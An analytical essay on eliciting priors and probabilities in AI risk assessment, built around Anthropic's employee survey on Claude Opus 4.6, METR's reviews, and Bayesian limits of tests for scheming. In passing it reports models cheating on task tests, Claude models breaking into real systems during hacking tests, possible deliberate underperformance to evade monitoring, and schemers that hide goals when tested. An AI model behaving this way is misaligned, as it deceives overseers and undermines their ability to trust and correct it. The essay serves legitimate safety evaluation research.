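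AI forecasters also have trouble predicting AI progress, as people do. In the summer of 2026, leading human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a famous set of open questions in mathematics, within the year. AI solved one in that time. Some specialists attribute such errors to a single run of bad luck, since a surprise about AI in general makes every forecast about it wrong at once. Others suspect the method, because good forecasters usually start from how often something has happened before and adjust a little, which works badly when the pace of progress keeps changing. Telling an AI forecaster to assume rapid progress doesn't fix this, because the forecaster raises all its estimates about AI without working out what rapid progress would imply.

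The project Harford describes, in which AI forecasters estimate future losses from AI, warrants caution. Their success at predicting elections is weak evidence of how well they will predict these losses, just as the tournament's short-term scores were weak evidence of accuracy about extinction.

The owners of an AI forecaster can give it only the information available before a certain date and ask it to predict something that has already happened, which is not possible with a human expert. Evaluators could use this to reconstruct a prior for a test that nobody forecast, provided that the underlying model's training data also ended before the result came out. The prior would be the system's and not the developer's, but readers could at least see how surprising the result should have been.

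## Developers' judgements and outside reviews

An AI forecaster can reconstruct a prior that nobody recorded, but the expectations of the developer's staff and the outside reviewers matter most. Both groups already write down their judgements about new models. To serve as a prior, such a judgement would have to be a probability for a clearly stated hypothesis, given before the relevant results were known. Anthropic came fairly close to collecting such priors in early 2026, when it asked 16 of its employees what Claude Opus 4.6 could do.

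### A survey of 16 employees

Anthropic wanted to show that Claude Opus 4.6 could not fully automate research, especially AI research. Its automated tests no longer helped, because the model had reached the top of most of them. The company therefore based its judgement mainly on the survey, according to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). The central question was whether the model could replace an entry-level Anthropic researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software and tools around it. Anthropic reported that none of the 16 respondents thought it could.

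The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". METR's main complaint was that this answer could mean any probability from 0% to 50%, which is far too wide a range to support a claim of very low risk.

Five of the 16 had at first given other answers. Three thought a replacement was likely and two thought it was already possible, as METR noted in its March review of the companion report on sabotage. If those five answers each mean at least 50%, the equal-weight average of all 16 first answers is between 16% and 66%, and hardly anyone would call even 16% "very low". Anthropic then contacted the five, and the final answers average between 0% and 50%.

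The survey's wording could also have biased the answers. Its title was "Opus 4.6 ASL 4 AI R&D Survey". ASL-4 is a level of Anthropic's safety policy that calls for stricter safeguards, and employees read in an opening line that their answers were one of the main inputs for ruling that level out or in. The table containing the central question referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR did not object to telling people what a survey is for, but it thought this phrase could anchor them to low answers, a problem it rated as minor.

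METR also doubted that the employees could answer the question well, however Anthropic worded it. In METR's own trial, programmers had misjudged how much AI was helping them, even after doing the work. In the survey, employees had to estimate something harder, the most that anyone could get out of a new model with better tools.

### Following up with one side

Anthropic explained that the five employees had been forecasting an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR saw no reason to think Anthropic had strongly pressured them, though it saw only summaries of the conversations. METR still worried that people might feel less free to give an alarming answer in a direct message than in a survey.

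One of the five never directly answered the question in the follow-up. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different" and counted the answer as a no. METR (2026) treated this as a significant error in the original risk report, which Anthropic was expected to correct. The correct count after the follow-up was 15 people who put the chance below 50% and one who gave no direct answer.

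The explanation is plausible, since experts often misread questions and a good facilitator follows up with them. But Anthropic followed up only with the people whose answers implied a higher risk, which can bias a count even if nobody feels pressured.

Suppose 100 employees take a survey and 30 of them believe that a model could do the job. A fifth of those 30 and a fifth of the other 70 misread the question and tick the wrong box, so the survey records 38 yeses, of which 24 are correct and 14 are mistaken. If the company contacts only those 38 people and corrects every mistake, it ends up with 24 yeses, because the six believers who ticked no by mistake are still recorded as noes. Contacting all 100 employees would have given the correct count of 30.

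### Right conclusion, weak evidence

METR agreed that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, but it would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the evidence in the original risk report. It agreed because of its own tests of the model and several months of public use, during which no credible report emerged of the model automating an important field.

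METR recommended several changes to the survey. Employees should be able to choose "Very unlikely within 3 mo (<1% chance)" or enter any percentage. The company should ask more people, describe how long each had used the model and with what access, and word the questions neutrally. METR also wanted evidence that would give earlier warning, such as changes in the efficiency of training methods or in research spending.

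Letting people enter a percentage would make the survey close to an elicitation, but it still wouldn't produce a prior in the usual sense, because the survey replaced a test that Anthropic no longer had. When a company argues from its researchers' expectations and then presents the opinions of similar researchers as the result, it risks counting the same beliefs twice. Such a survey would be more useful if it were run before a test.

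The question may also have been too narrow. METR pointed out that AI could greatly speed up progress without replacing any researcher, for example if humans chose the direction and AI ran all the experiments. An employee could honestly answer "under 50%" and still expect such a speed-up.

### Access, money and publication terms

Employees know things about a model that outsiders don't, such as how training went and what unreleased versions can do. They also work for a company with a lot of money at stake. Anthropic and its existing shareholders, for example, could raise up to $64.4 billion by selling shares to the public under the terms the company filed on 10 November 2026, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). At the top of the price range, the company would be worth about $1.02 trillion.

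This stake can push estimates in either direction. A finding that a model is dangerous can delay a release and require expensive safeguards, so staff may be tempted to understate the danger. But investors like to hear that progress is fast, which gives a company a reason to exaggerate its models' capabilities.

A company can also get facts wrong despite its access. For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR asked how much training had put pressure on the model's written reasoning, since such pressure can teach a model to leave its intentions out of what it writes. Anthropic first indicated that the pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

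METR is more independent than the developers. It is funded by donations and takes no payment for its reviews, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. But METR acknowledges on its website that AI companies give it access to their models and free use of them, and a harsh reviewer might fear losing both. An organisation founded to study the dangers of AI could also be biased towards finding them. Neither possibility is evidence that any particular review was wrong, but readers have no record of the reviewers' prior probabilities to check the reviews against.

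Reviews of Anthropic have varied a lot in their terms. The October 2026 review by Jurkovic and colleagues was the lightest, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) was the deepest. Jurkovic and colleagues expect different terms in future.

| Review | What METR saw | Anthropic's rights before publication | What Anthropic removed |
|---|---|---|---|
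| October 2025, sabotage | Unredacted report, internal review, answers from staff | Review under a nondisclosure agreement | Nothing |
| March 2026, sabotage | Unredacted report, draft internal review, answers to over two dozen questions | Redaction and veto | Details in one minor point |
| April 2026, automated research | Details of the survey and of internal monitoring | Redaction and veto | Nothing |
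| October 2026, misalignment | Internal report only | Redaction and veto | Nothing |
| November 2026, pace of research | Extensive internal data, about 15 interviews | Redaction of non-public information | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

Anthropic's restraint in the first four reviews is reassuring, although a reviewer who knows about a veto may soften a draft before anyone asks.

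The order of work is a bigger obstacle to using these reviews as priors. For both sabotage reviews, METR's formal work began when Anthropic sent it a draft risk report that already contained an argument and a conclusion. The two sides then exchanged questions and revisions for weeks. In 2025, the number of issues METR listed fell from 23 to 12 during this exchange, partly because Anthropic improved its report. METR's final judgement is therefore a posterior that may have moved towards the conclusion in Anthropic's draft, and its agreement is not a second, independent opinion.

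### Agreeing on a phrase

In 2025, Anthropic described the risk of sabotage from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 as "very low but not negligible". METR agreed with the conclusion but called the risk "low" in one place and "very low" in another. In March 2026, Anthropic used its 2025 phrase again for Claude Opus 4.6, and METR repeated it.

People may mean different probabilities by the same phrase. In 1951, American intelligence analysts wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia that year was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, one of the officials responsible, meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. He later asked the colleagues who had approved the wording what they had meant by it. As he recalled in his 1964 essay *Words of Estimative Probability*, their answers ranged from about 20% to about 80%.

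Official definitions don't ensure that readers interpret probability phrases as intended. The UN's climate panel defines "very unlikely" as a probability below 10%. In a 2014 study by David Budescu and colleagues, people in 24 countries read sentences from the panel's reports and tended to interpret such phrases as closer to 50% than the panel intended. Their interpretations were closer to the official meanings when each sentence gave the numerical range beside the phrase.

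Phrases such as "very low" are especially uninformative about rare disasters, because they can mean either 1% or 0.01%. Suppose Anthropic meant 0.1% and METR meant 2%. If a catastrophe would be 200 times as bad as a delay, Anthropic should delay the release when the probability is above 0.5%. METR's estimate would then favour a delay and Anthropic's would not, even though both had agreed to the same wording. Nobody knows whether their estimates differed this much in March 2026, because neither published a number.

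A verbal estimate can also stay the same while the probability behind it changes. Between the two reviews, the models became more capable and METR's doubts grew. In tests of how long a task each model could complete, METR caught Claude Opus 4.6 cheating in 19 runs and its predecessor in five, although it didn't check the two in the same way. It also thought the survey of 16 employees would not reliably catch dangerous new abilities. If these developments had raised METR's estimate tenfold, from 0.1% to 1%, "very low but not negligible" would still have fitted.

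The problem gets worse when an argument has several parts. In its August 2026 report, Anthropic supports the claim that severe hidden misalignment is "very unlikely" with four other claims, each graded "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". The conclusion may well be reasonable, but nobody can calculate whether it follows from those grades.

### A threshold met by expectation

In the dispute over Anthropic's threshold for AI-assisted research, the wording mattered even though numbers were available. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that by the time AI doubles its pace of progress, the company plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens in its AI development. RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.

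In August 2026, Anthropic reported publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version of the report was less definite, with a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that the overall speedup might plausibly have passed two. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

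METR's own estimate in November was also about two. On Anthropic's index of benchmark scores, the pace since October 2025 was 1.9 times the earlier pace (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), The Indian Express reported. Anthropic had published a figure of 1.7 shortly before, and Infobae attributes the difference to METR's inclusion of newer models that Anthropic had not released. The estimate depends even more on the method than on the data. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and drops to 1.4 if other companies' models are included.

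If we treat the interval around 1.9 as a rough bell curve, the chance that the true figure was above two is about 40%. "Not yet by a factor of 2" and "about twice as fast" are both fair summaries of that evidence, and they leave readers with opposite impressions. A published probability of 40% would have favoured neither. (The index also measures only well-specified tasks, so the chance that research as a whole had doubled in speed could be quite different.)

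In a comment that Mowshowitz quotes, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, concluded from METR's report that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic reached the same conclusion in a securities filing five days after METR published, but based it on what the company expected from future models and its overall rate of progress.

Acting on an expectation is sensible when safeguards take months to build, because a rule that requires proof could take effect too late. But because the filing gave no probability, outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic was 55% or 99% confident. They could have scored a forecast such as "an 80% chance that progress over the next 12 months will be at least twice the old rate", if Anthropic had also said how progress would be measured.

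The missing numbers matter more because of Anthropic's redactions. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's co-founders, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). The worry is reasonable, but it applies much less to probabilities than to data. Suppose METR had put the probability that the pace had doubled at 20% before seeing any internal records, and at 60% afterwards. Its odds would have risen from 0.25 to 1.5, so readers could tell, without seeing the secret evidence, that METR found it about six times as likely if the pace had doubled as if it hadn't.

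### What the EU code requires

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, lets companies keep describing risk in words instead of numbers. Anthropic and OpenAI are among the companies that signed it. Under the chapter on safety and security, signatories commit to estimating the probability and severity of harm from each systemic risk, meaning a danger large enough to affect society as a whole. They may give the estimate as a probability distribution or a range of percentages, but also as a rating such as "moderate" or a pair such as "unlikely" and "high impact", so "very low but not negligible" would probably be acceptable.

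Under the code, signatories must take the results of their evaluations into account when they estimate a risk. This makes the estimate a posterior, but the code doesn't require anyone to record a prior before the evaluations.

Another provision comes closer by requiring companies to estimate when they will build a model that exceeds the highest risk tier they have reached so far. Companies define the tiers for each risk, usually by what a model can do. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and it can draw on surveys and pooled forecasts. Companies must also explain their assumptions and uncertainties. Events will eventually show whether the estimate was accurate, but it concerns the date of a capability, not the chance that a particular model is dangerous.

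### Sealed priors from both sides

METR has asked Anthropic for something similar. In 2025 it recommended "more proactive predictions about model performance", and in March 2026 it complained of too few falsifiable predictions about which long tasks Claude Opus 4.6 could complete. Anthropic already makes some numerical predictions internally, since the data METR saw in the autumn included forecasts of a future model's scores, but the two organisations have not agreed on an order of work.

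The developer and the outside reviewers would first agree on the hypothesis, the test and the date of the first result. The reviewers would then write down their probabilities before opening the developer's draft, and the employees would write down theirs without showing them to managers. Each person would enter a percentage of their choice for the hypothesis and another for the chance that a dangerous model would pass the test. The dispute over Claude Opus 4.6 showed that they may differ most on the second figure.

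Next, someone has to seal the answers. An outside body could hold them, or each side could publish a hash, a short code computed from a file that changes if anyone alters the file. The file should include a long string of random characters. Without it, someone could discover an answer by computing the hash for every percentage from 0 to 100 and seeing which one matches.

After sealing their first answers, the two sides would share background evidence that doesn't include the test result, such as training records and earlier models' performance, and seal a second set. The change between the two sets would show how much of the disagreement came from unequal access to evidence. The developer would run the test only after the second set was sealed. Both sides would record their posteriors separately before discussing the result, and then open all the answers. If an organiser suspects that people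 misread a question, they should go back to everyone who answered it, preferably before anyone knows the result.

The hard part in practice is deciding what counts as "before" an evaluation. Developers test models throughout training, so weeks before an evaluation formally begins, some employees will know roughly how it will turn out. The company could ask them before the main training run, or ask colleagues who haven't seen the model and label everyone else's answers as posteriors. Reviewers would also need to start earlier, which a company rushing towards a release may not welcome. Asking for probabilities would otherwise take little extra effort, since the sixteen people who ticked a box could have entered a percentage in the same time.

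## Whether test results can settle disagreements about misalignment

Sealed priors would show how much a test result changes each side's estimate, but the change may be small. A clean result brings a developer and a reviewer closer together only if a dangerous model would be much less likely than a harmless one to produce it. Testers can often design a test that meets this condition for a dangerous capability, because a model that can do a task will usually do it when they ask in the right way. A hidden goal is harder to test for because a model that has one may behave well to avoid exposing it.

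### Why a dangerous model might pass

In *Empirical work that might shed light on scheming*, Joe Carlsmith considers models that "scheme", meaning they perform well in training in order to gain power later. Testers most want to know what such a model would do if it could escape or seize control. They can't safely give it a real opportunity, and a fake one works only if it fools the model. Holden Karnofsky, who writes about AI risk, calls this the King Lear problem. Lear wants to know how his daughters will treat him once he gives up his power, but he questions them while he still has it.

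Much depends on evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise a test. In the worked example, a dangerous model passes the sensitive test with probability 0.30. Suppose this is true only when the model doesn't recognise the test, and that a dangerous model that does recognise it passes as often as a harmless one, with probability 0.95. If *a* is the chance that a dangerous model recognises the test, then

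P(clean | dangerous) = 0.95a + 0.30(1 − a)

Dividing this by 0.95 gives the likelihood ratio of a clean result, which approaches 1 as *a* grows:

| Chance that a dangerous model recognises the test | Likelihood ratio of a clean result | Reviewer's 20% after a clean result | Likelihood ratio of an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.316 | 7.3% | 14 |
| 50% | 0.658 | 14% | 7.5 |
| 90% | 0.932 | 19% | 2.3 |
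| 100% | 1 | 20% | 1 |

At about 92%, the sensitive test becomes no better than the insensitive one.

Testers can't estimate *a* from how often today's models seem to notice a test. If those models are harmless, they have far less reason than a schemer would to look for signs of one. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, makes this objection to Anthropic's August 2026 argument that evaluation awareness only partly undermines its tests. He thinks it undermines them much more if the model is dangerously misaligned, which is the case *a* describes.

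Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic says its models may recognise tests more consistently than its researchers believe, and admits that its ways of measuring this are imperfect. The company also warns that a model could deliberately do badly on a capability test, perhaps to improve its chances of release or to reduce the monitoring it faces.

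An alarming test result is evidence, but people can disagree about what it is evidence of. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during hacking tests. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the company told Congress in a letter that the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration, rather than evidence of misaligned goals", but later walked the letter back. In its September assessment, the company instead judged the behaviour misaligned because the models had discounted signs that their surroundings were real, though it found no attempt at concealment.

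A reviewer could reasonably conclude from these incidents that the models are reckless without becoming more confident that they have a hidden goal. A model with a long-term plan would have had good reason not to draw attention to itself by breaking into a stranger's computers.

### Repeating the test

If the tests are independent, the reviewer needs three clean results from the sensitive test, or sixty from the insensitive one, to lower their probability from 20% to below 1%. Repeated tests of one model are rarely independent, because a model that recognises one staged scenario will probably recognise others that the same team wrote.

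Suppose that a fifth of dangerous models would see through every test and pass as often as harmless ones, while the rest would pass only about 14% of the time. Averaged over all dangerous models, the pass rate is still 0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.1375 = 0.30, so a single clean result has the same likelihood ratio as before. The difference appears when the company repeats the test:

| Clean results in a row | Reviewer, if the tests are independent | Reviewer, if a fifth of dangerous models pass as often as harmless ones |
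|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.3% | 7.3% |
| 2 | 2.4% | 5.1% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 4.8% |
| 10 | 0.0002% | 4.8% |

After three clean results, the reviewer has almost ruled out the dangerous models that the tests can catch. More tests of the same sort can't rule out dangerous models that see through them, so the reviewer's estimate never falls below about 4.8%. A company that announces ten clean results instead of three therefore gives this reviewer almost no new information. Clean results could bring the estimate down to 1% only if the reviewer believed that fewer than about 4% of dangerous models could see through all the tests.

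Studying the components of scheming separately, as Carlsmith suggests, would provide more useful evidence. A schemer has to understand that it is in training, have goals that extend beyond the current training task, and perform well in training as a strategy for gaining power. Researchers can study how far ahead goals extend in models that don't yet understand their situation and so have no reason to pretend. They can also give a model a bad goal on purpose and see whether further training removes it.

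These experiments provide evidence about how often training produces a model with a hidden goal, not about whether a particular finished model has one. The developer and the reviewer should have based their priors of 1% and 20% on this kind of evidence. Because the models in these experiments aren't trying to mislead anyone, the results may narrow the disagreement more than another clean test would, but only if both sides accept that artificial, simplified cases resemble what happens in ordinary training.

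### When opinions merge

A famous theorem seems to promise that evidence will eventually bring people together. In *Merging of Opinions with Increasing Information* (1962), the statisticians David Blackwell and Lester Dubins considered two people who see the same endless series of observations and update by Bayes' rule. Unlike Aumann's theorem, theirs doesn't require a common prior. It requires only that the second person give some probability to everything that the first considers possible. If P and Q are the two people's probabilities, the condition is that whenever Q gives an event a probability of zero, so does P. Then, with probability 1 according to P,

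the largest gap between P(A | x₁, …, xₙ) and Q(A | x₁, …, xₙ) → 0 as n → ∞

where the x's are the observations so far and A can be any event that concerns future observations. In other words, the first person should be certain that the second person's forecasts will come to match their own.

The theorem works well for capabilities. In the earlier example, the tentative and firm experts had means of 1.7% and 6.7% after 50 failures, but after 1,000 failures they would be at about 0.1% and 0.9%. Both experts are forecasting what the test measures, so they must end up agreeing if they keep testing.

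For a hidden goal, the theorem guarantees that forecasts of test results will converge, but not that opinions about the danger will. Suppose the developer believes that the test is sensitive, while the reviewer believes that a dangerous model would always recognise it and pass as often as a harmless one. After ten clean results, the developer's probability of danger has fallen from 1% to about one in ten million, while the reviewer's is still 20%. Yet both now expect the next test to come out clean with probability 95%, and no further observation of this kind will bring their opinions about the danger together.

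The condition about possibilities is also stricter than it looks, because it applies to patterns over the whole series. The developer gives a 1% probability to the model being dangerous and passing only 30% of tests in the long run. The reviewer is certain that every model passes 95% of the time, so gives that pattern no probability. If the model did pass only 30% of its tests, the reviewer would keep forecasting a 95% pass rate forever. Both can avoid this problem by allowing for some doubt about how sensitive the test is.

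Finally, Blackwell and Dubins proved a result about the limit, with no bound on how long it takes to get close to it. A company runs a limited number of tests before a release and often replaces the model within months. Evidence about the old model still bears on the new one if the company trained both in the same way, but the developer and the reviewer may disagree about that too.

### What conditional forecasts commit people to

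Before a test, people can still make conditional forecasts, as in the Active Site survey. Their prior has to equal the average of these forecasts, weighted by how likely each result is. For a test of a hypothesis H,

P(H) = P(alarm) × P(H | alarm) + P(clean) × P(H | clean)

For the reviewer and the sensitive test, the right-hand side is 0.18 × 77.8% + 0.82 × 7.3%, which is 20%, the reviewer's prior.

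People can still sometimes predict which way they will move. The reviewer should be 82% confident of becoming less worried, because the small chance of a large rise balances the large chance of a smaller fall. But a reviewer who would become more worried after an alarm has to become at least slightly less worried after a clean result. In *Predictable updating about AI risk*, Carlsmith recalls someone concerned about AI saying that he would accept empirical arguments for worry but only theoretical arguments for comfort, and objects that evidence doesn't work like that.

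The two changes can differ greatly in size, though. With the insensitive test, the reviewer's estimate would rise to 33% after an alarm but fall only to 19% after a clean result, so a reviewer who barely reacts to a clean result may be consistent. A panel can check by asking how likely the reviewer thought an alarm was. Someone who says 20% now, expects an alarm with probability 30% and would then move to 90% has made a mistake, because the alarm alone contributes 27 points to the average, which should equal 20%.

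The same rule limits how much more worried anyone can expect to become. Nobody should give their estimate more than a 50% chance of ever doubling, or more than a 10% chance of ever rising tenfold. If the developer, at 1%, thought there was a 20% chance of later reaching 10%, that possibility alone would bring the average of the developer's expected future estimates to at least 2%. Carlsmith applies the limit to the philosopher David Thorstad, who had put the probability of an AI catastrophe at one in five million. Someone with that estimate must be at least 99.99% sure of never seeing evidence that would raise it above 0.2%.

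In 2023, when GPT-6 was still hypothetical, Carlsmith imagined someone who thinks it 80% likely that GPT-6 will be "scary smart", and who would put the probability of catastrophe at 50% if it is and 10% if it isn't. That person's overall estimate at that point should be 42% (0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10%). But people often answer from gut feeling, without yet taking the future model seriously. They might guess 20% for the scary case, which gives an overall estimate of 18%, and then jump to 50% when they see the model.

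Such a person could lose money predictably. Suppose a ticket pays $100 in a catastrophe, and they agree to sell it for $30 if GPT-6 turns out to be scary. At 20%, the ticket is worth $20 to them, so the deal looks good. When the model arrives and they move to 50%, they have to sell the ticket for $30 even though they now value it at $50.

Carlsmith thinks he made this mistake himself. In 2021 he put the probability of catastrophe by 2070 at 5%, and gave a 65% chance that people would develop the advanced systems that could cause one. Together, these figures implied that he would put the chance of catastrophe at only about 8% if such systems existed. On reflection, he expected to be more frightened than that, and he soon more than doubled his estimate. Under the rule, he should have given an increase that large less than a 50% chance. He suspects he raised the estimate because he had been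 wrong rather than because he had received surprising evidence.

A steady rise in worry can be reasonable. Carlsmith credits the researcher Katja Grace with the example of a boat on a river. You think there is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead and a 10% chance that any waterfall is big enough to kill you, so your risk of death is 8%. If there is no waterfall, you will see a sign saying so after one mile. So you are 80% confident that you will pass that point without seeing a sign and raise your estimate to 10%, even though you will probably survive. A developer who thinks that only very capable models could be dangerous might likewise become more worried as its models improve, despite clean tests. But the missing sign justifies a rise only from 8% to 10%, so raising your estimate to 50% would still be a mistake.

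These checks have limits. Someone pressed for the probability that the next president will be a potato might say one in 10⁵⁰ and then one in 10⁴⁰, but the inconsistency matters little. People also shouldn't defer to later estimates that they expect to be irrational, such as those of a nervous flyer who will overestimate the risk once on the plane. Someone who discovers that an old estimate was far too low should correct it at once, even if the correction looks absurd by the standards of the old estimate. When a panel finds an inconsistency, it is best to ask the expert to reconsider before the test, while both numbers can still change.

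### Eight weeks of looking for a decisive question

If a test can't settle a disagreement by itself, the people who disagree might still find one that would help. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report an adversarial collaboration, a study that people on opposite sides work on together. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 AI risk sceptics and 11 people concerned about AI risk. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters and two were specialists. The concerned participants were all specialists, recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and by others in the effective altruism community.

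Over eight weeks, the sceptics and concerned participants read background material, made forecasts, and argued online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. They looked for "cruxes", questions that would mostly be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would change their estimates of the probability of catastrophe by 2100 as much as possible.

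| Median answer | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 (start of project) | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI outperforms humans in over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| AI does severe harm to humanity within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Year in which AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

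Many participants didn't attribute even these small changes to the arguments they had heard. Each group could summarise the other's case well, so misunderstanding wasn't the main problem.

When it resolves in 2030, one of the top cruxes should close about 1.2 points of a 22.7-point gap between a typical pair of participants. Nineteen such questions would close the whole gap if their effects added up. But if testers find models seeking power, it is also more likely that models can do other alarming things, so the effects would overlap. Rosenberg and colleagues did not measure how much.

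A more encouraging measure compares each question with an oracle that reveals whether AI will cause a catastrophe. For at least half the participants in each group, some question was at least 5% to 10% as informative as the oracle. Each side can learn a lot from the questions without moving closer to agreement, particularly if the questions that matter to one side matter little to the other.

Even a good test may not settle the disagreement between the developer and the reviewer. Neither expects their own estimate to change on average, but each expects the other's to move closer to theirs. Using the developer's probabilities for the sensitive test, the reviewer's estimate should fall on average from 20% to about 11%. Using the reviewer's, the developer's estimate should rise on average from 1% to only about 2.5%. The developer therefore expects the gap to narrow by 8.7 points, while the reviewer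 expects it to narrow by 1.5. For the insensitive test, both figures are close to zero. As Rosenberg and colleagues point out, if people could easily find a question that would resolve their disagreement, they would probably disagree less already.

One of the strongest cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous capabilities, such as copying itself without help and avoiding shutdown. The sceptics distrusted theoretical arguments but would respond to a real demonstration. The concerned group would be somewhat reassured if AI progressed for years without one. On most other subjects, the two sides wanted different evidence. The concerned group's best questions were about alignment research, and the sceptics' were about lethal technologies and harmful attempts by AI to gain power. Near-term economic effects and progress on many ordinary AI capabilities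 would do little to change either side's views.

### What the two groups disagreed about

Both groups expected powerful AI this century, and their estimates of severe harm over the next thousand years were close. They disagreed mainly about how soon the harm would come. The sceptics expected the world to keep changing slowly, and some thought that weak physical abilities and a long tail of difficult tasks would hold AI back. The concerned group reasoned from the extinctions that often followed the arrival of humans, and feared that AI much more capable than people would have the same effect.

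Rosenberg and colleagues identify four expectations behind the gap: how long AI will take to far surpass humans in every relevant field, how often AI systems will develop goals that could lead to extinction, whether killing everyone will remain difficult for an advanced AI, and how well society will respond. A test for hidden goals bears mainly on how often such goals arise, so even a perfect test of today's models would leave much of the participants' disagreement unresolved.

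The concerned participants also gave more weight to multi-step theoretical arguments, which the sceptics thought were a poor guide to the future. One reader of the study suggested that this had less to do with temperament than with what each group was predicting, because anyone who predicts a break with the past has to explain why it will happen. Another replied that long arguments about the future usually turn out wrong, whatever the reason for making them. Both can be right, but more data about one model might not resolve the disagreement, because each group decides how much a result should count partly from its general views about which kinds of reasoning to trust.

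Another highly informative question for both groups was whether their peers would change their minds. A change of mind among peers is a sensible guide only if those peers have seen something new.

The study had only 22 participants, whom the organisers chose because they disagreed, so the participants' failure to agree doesn't show that typical developers and reviewers would fail too. Developers and reviewers usually disagree less, and they can often examine the same model. But they are likely to spend much less than 31 hours on each other's arguments.

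### A published prior for scheming

Few people have published a probability for a misalignment hypothesis along with their reasons. Carlsmith did so in his longer report on scheming, which includes his discussion of experiments. He considered a model that is somewhat more capable than humans, pursues goals coherently, understands its own situation, and was trained by ordinary methods on long real-world tasks. He gave about a 25% probability that such a model would perform well in training in substantial part to gain power later for itself or other AIs.

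He worries mainly because doing well in training might be a good way to gain power, in which case a wide range of goals would lead a model to try to do well. Training that rewards good performance could then easily produce a schemer. But training might change the model's goals even while it pretends, so scheming wouldn't protect them. A schemer also puts effort into planning that an honest model can put into the task, and training may penalize the schemer for this.

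*Thinking about reasoning models made me less worried about scheming*, a later essay, argues for about 15%. Its author would have guessed 25% in 2022, before models such as DeepSeek's R1, which write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. These models know a lot about AI training, have room to think about taking power, and sometimes cheat to get rewards. Yet in ordinary training their written reasoning shows no sign of scheming. The author thinks this is because the models learned mostly from human writing, in which people working hard on mathematics problems are rarely plotting, and later training changes the models too little to override this pattern.

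A fall from 25% to 15% implies a likelihood ratio of about 0.53, meaning the author considers the new evidence roughly half as likely if early advanced systems will scheme as if they won't. The update is modest, and its size depends on whether the models' written reasoning reflects their actual reasoning. A commenter objected that one OpenAI model's written reasoning did include long speculation about how its developers would reward it, and became harder to read during training. The author replied that those examples came from settings designed to tempt the model, and narrowed the claim to ordinary training.

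The two figures may differ partly because the questions were different. Carlsmith assumed ordinary training methods for his 25%, and thought fairly simple precautions might reduce the risk. The 15% already allows for such precautions, and it applies to the first AIs that can speed up alignment research tenfold. Neither figure is a prior for a particular model, but a reviewer could start from one of them and explain why the probability for today's models should be higher or lower.

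The later essay also attaches probabilities to experiments that anyone could run, which would help a panel. For example, the author is 80% confident that training a model to scheme when it reasons at length but behave well when it answers directly would take at least one and a half times as many examples as training it only to scheme. Failed predictions of this kind would weaken the argument for 15% even if no one had caught a schemer.

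### Arguing from what nobody has observed

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report relies heavily on the absence of observed misalignment. The company distinguishes pervasive misalignment, which would appear across many kinds of situations, from context-dependent misalignment, which appears only in situations narrow enough for tests to miss. It judges that severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to exist unnoticed. It argues that earlier models trained in similar ways showed none, that models that researchers deliberately made misaligned were easy to recognise, and that it found none when it assessed the current models.

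All of this depends on what Anthropic calls Claim 1, that its models are "unlikely to have strong covert capabilities". A model with such capabilities could plan and act against its developers without their noticing. If Claim 1 is true, a clean record is strong evidence against serious misalignment, because a badly misaligned model would probably have exposed itself by now. If it is false, a model would be expected to have a clean record whether or not it was misaligned. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic acknowledges many of its other claims would then fail too. The separate arguments for safety share this assumption, so they can't be multiplied together as if they were independent.

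In the repeated-test example, a fifth of dangerous models have strong covert capabilities and pass as often as harmless ones. If "unlikely" means 20%, no number of clean results can bring a reviewer who started at 20% below 4.8%. To end at 1%, the reviewer would have to start no higher than about 4.8%. If "unlikely" means less than 4%, the clean record could bring the reviewer who started at 20% to 1%. The argument therefore requires either a low prior for misalignment or a very low probability that a misaligned model could hide it. A developer who starts at 1% already holds that conclusion without the tests or Claim 1.

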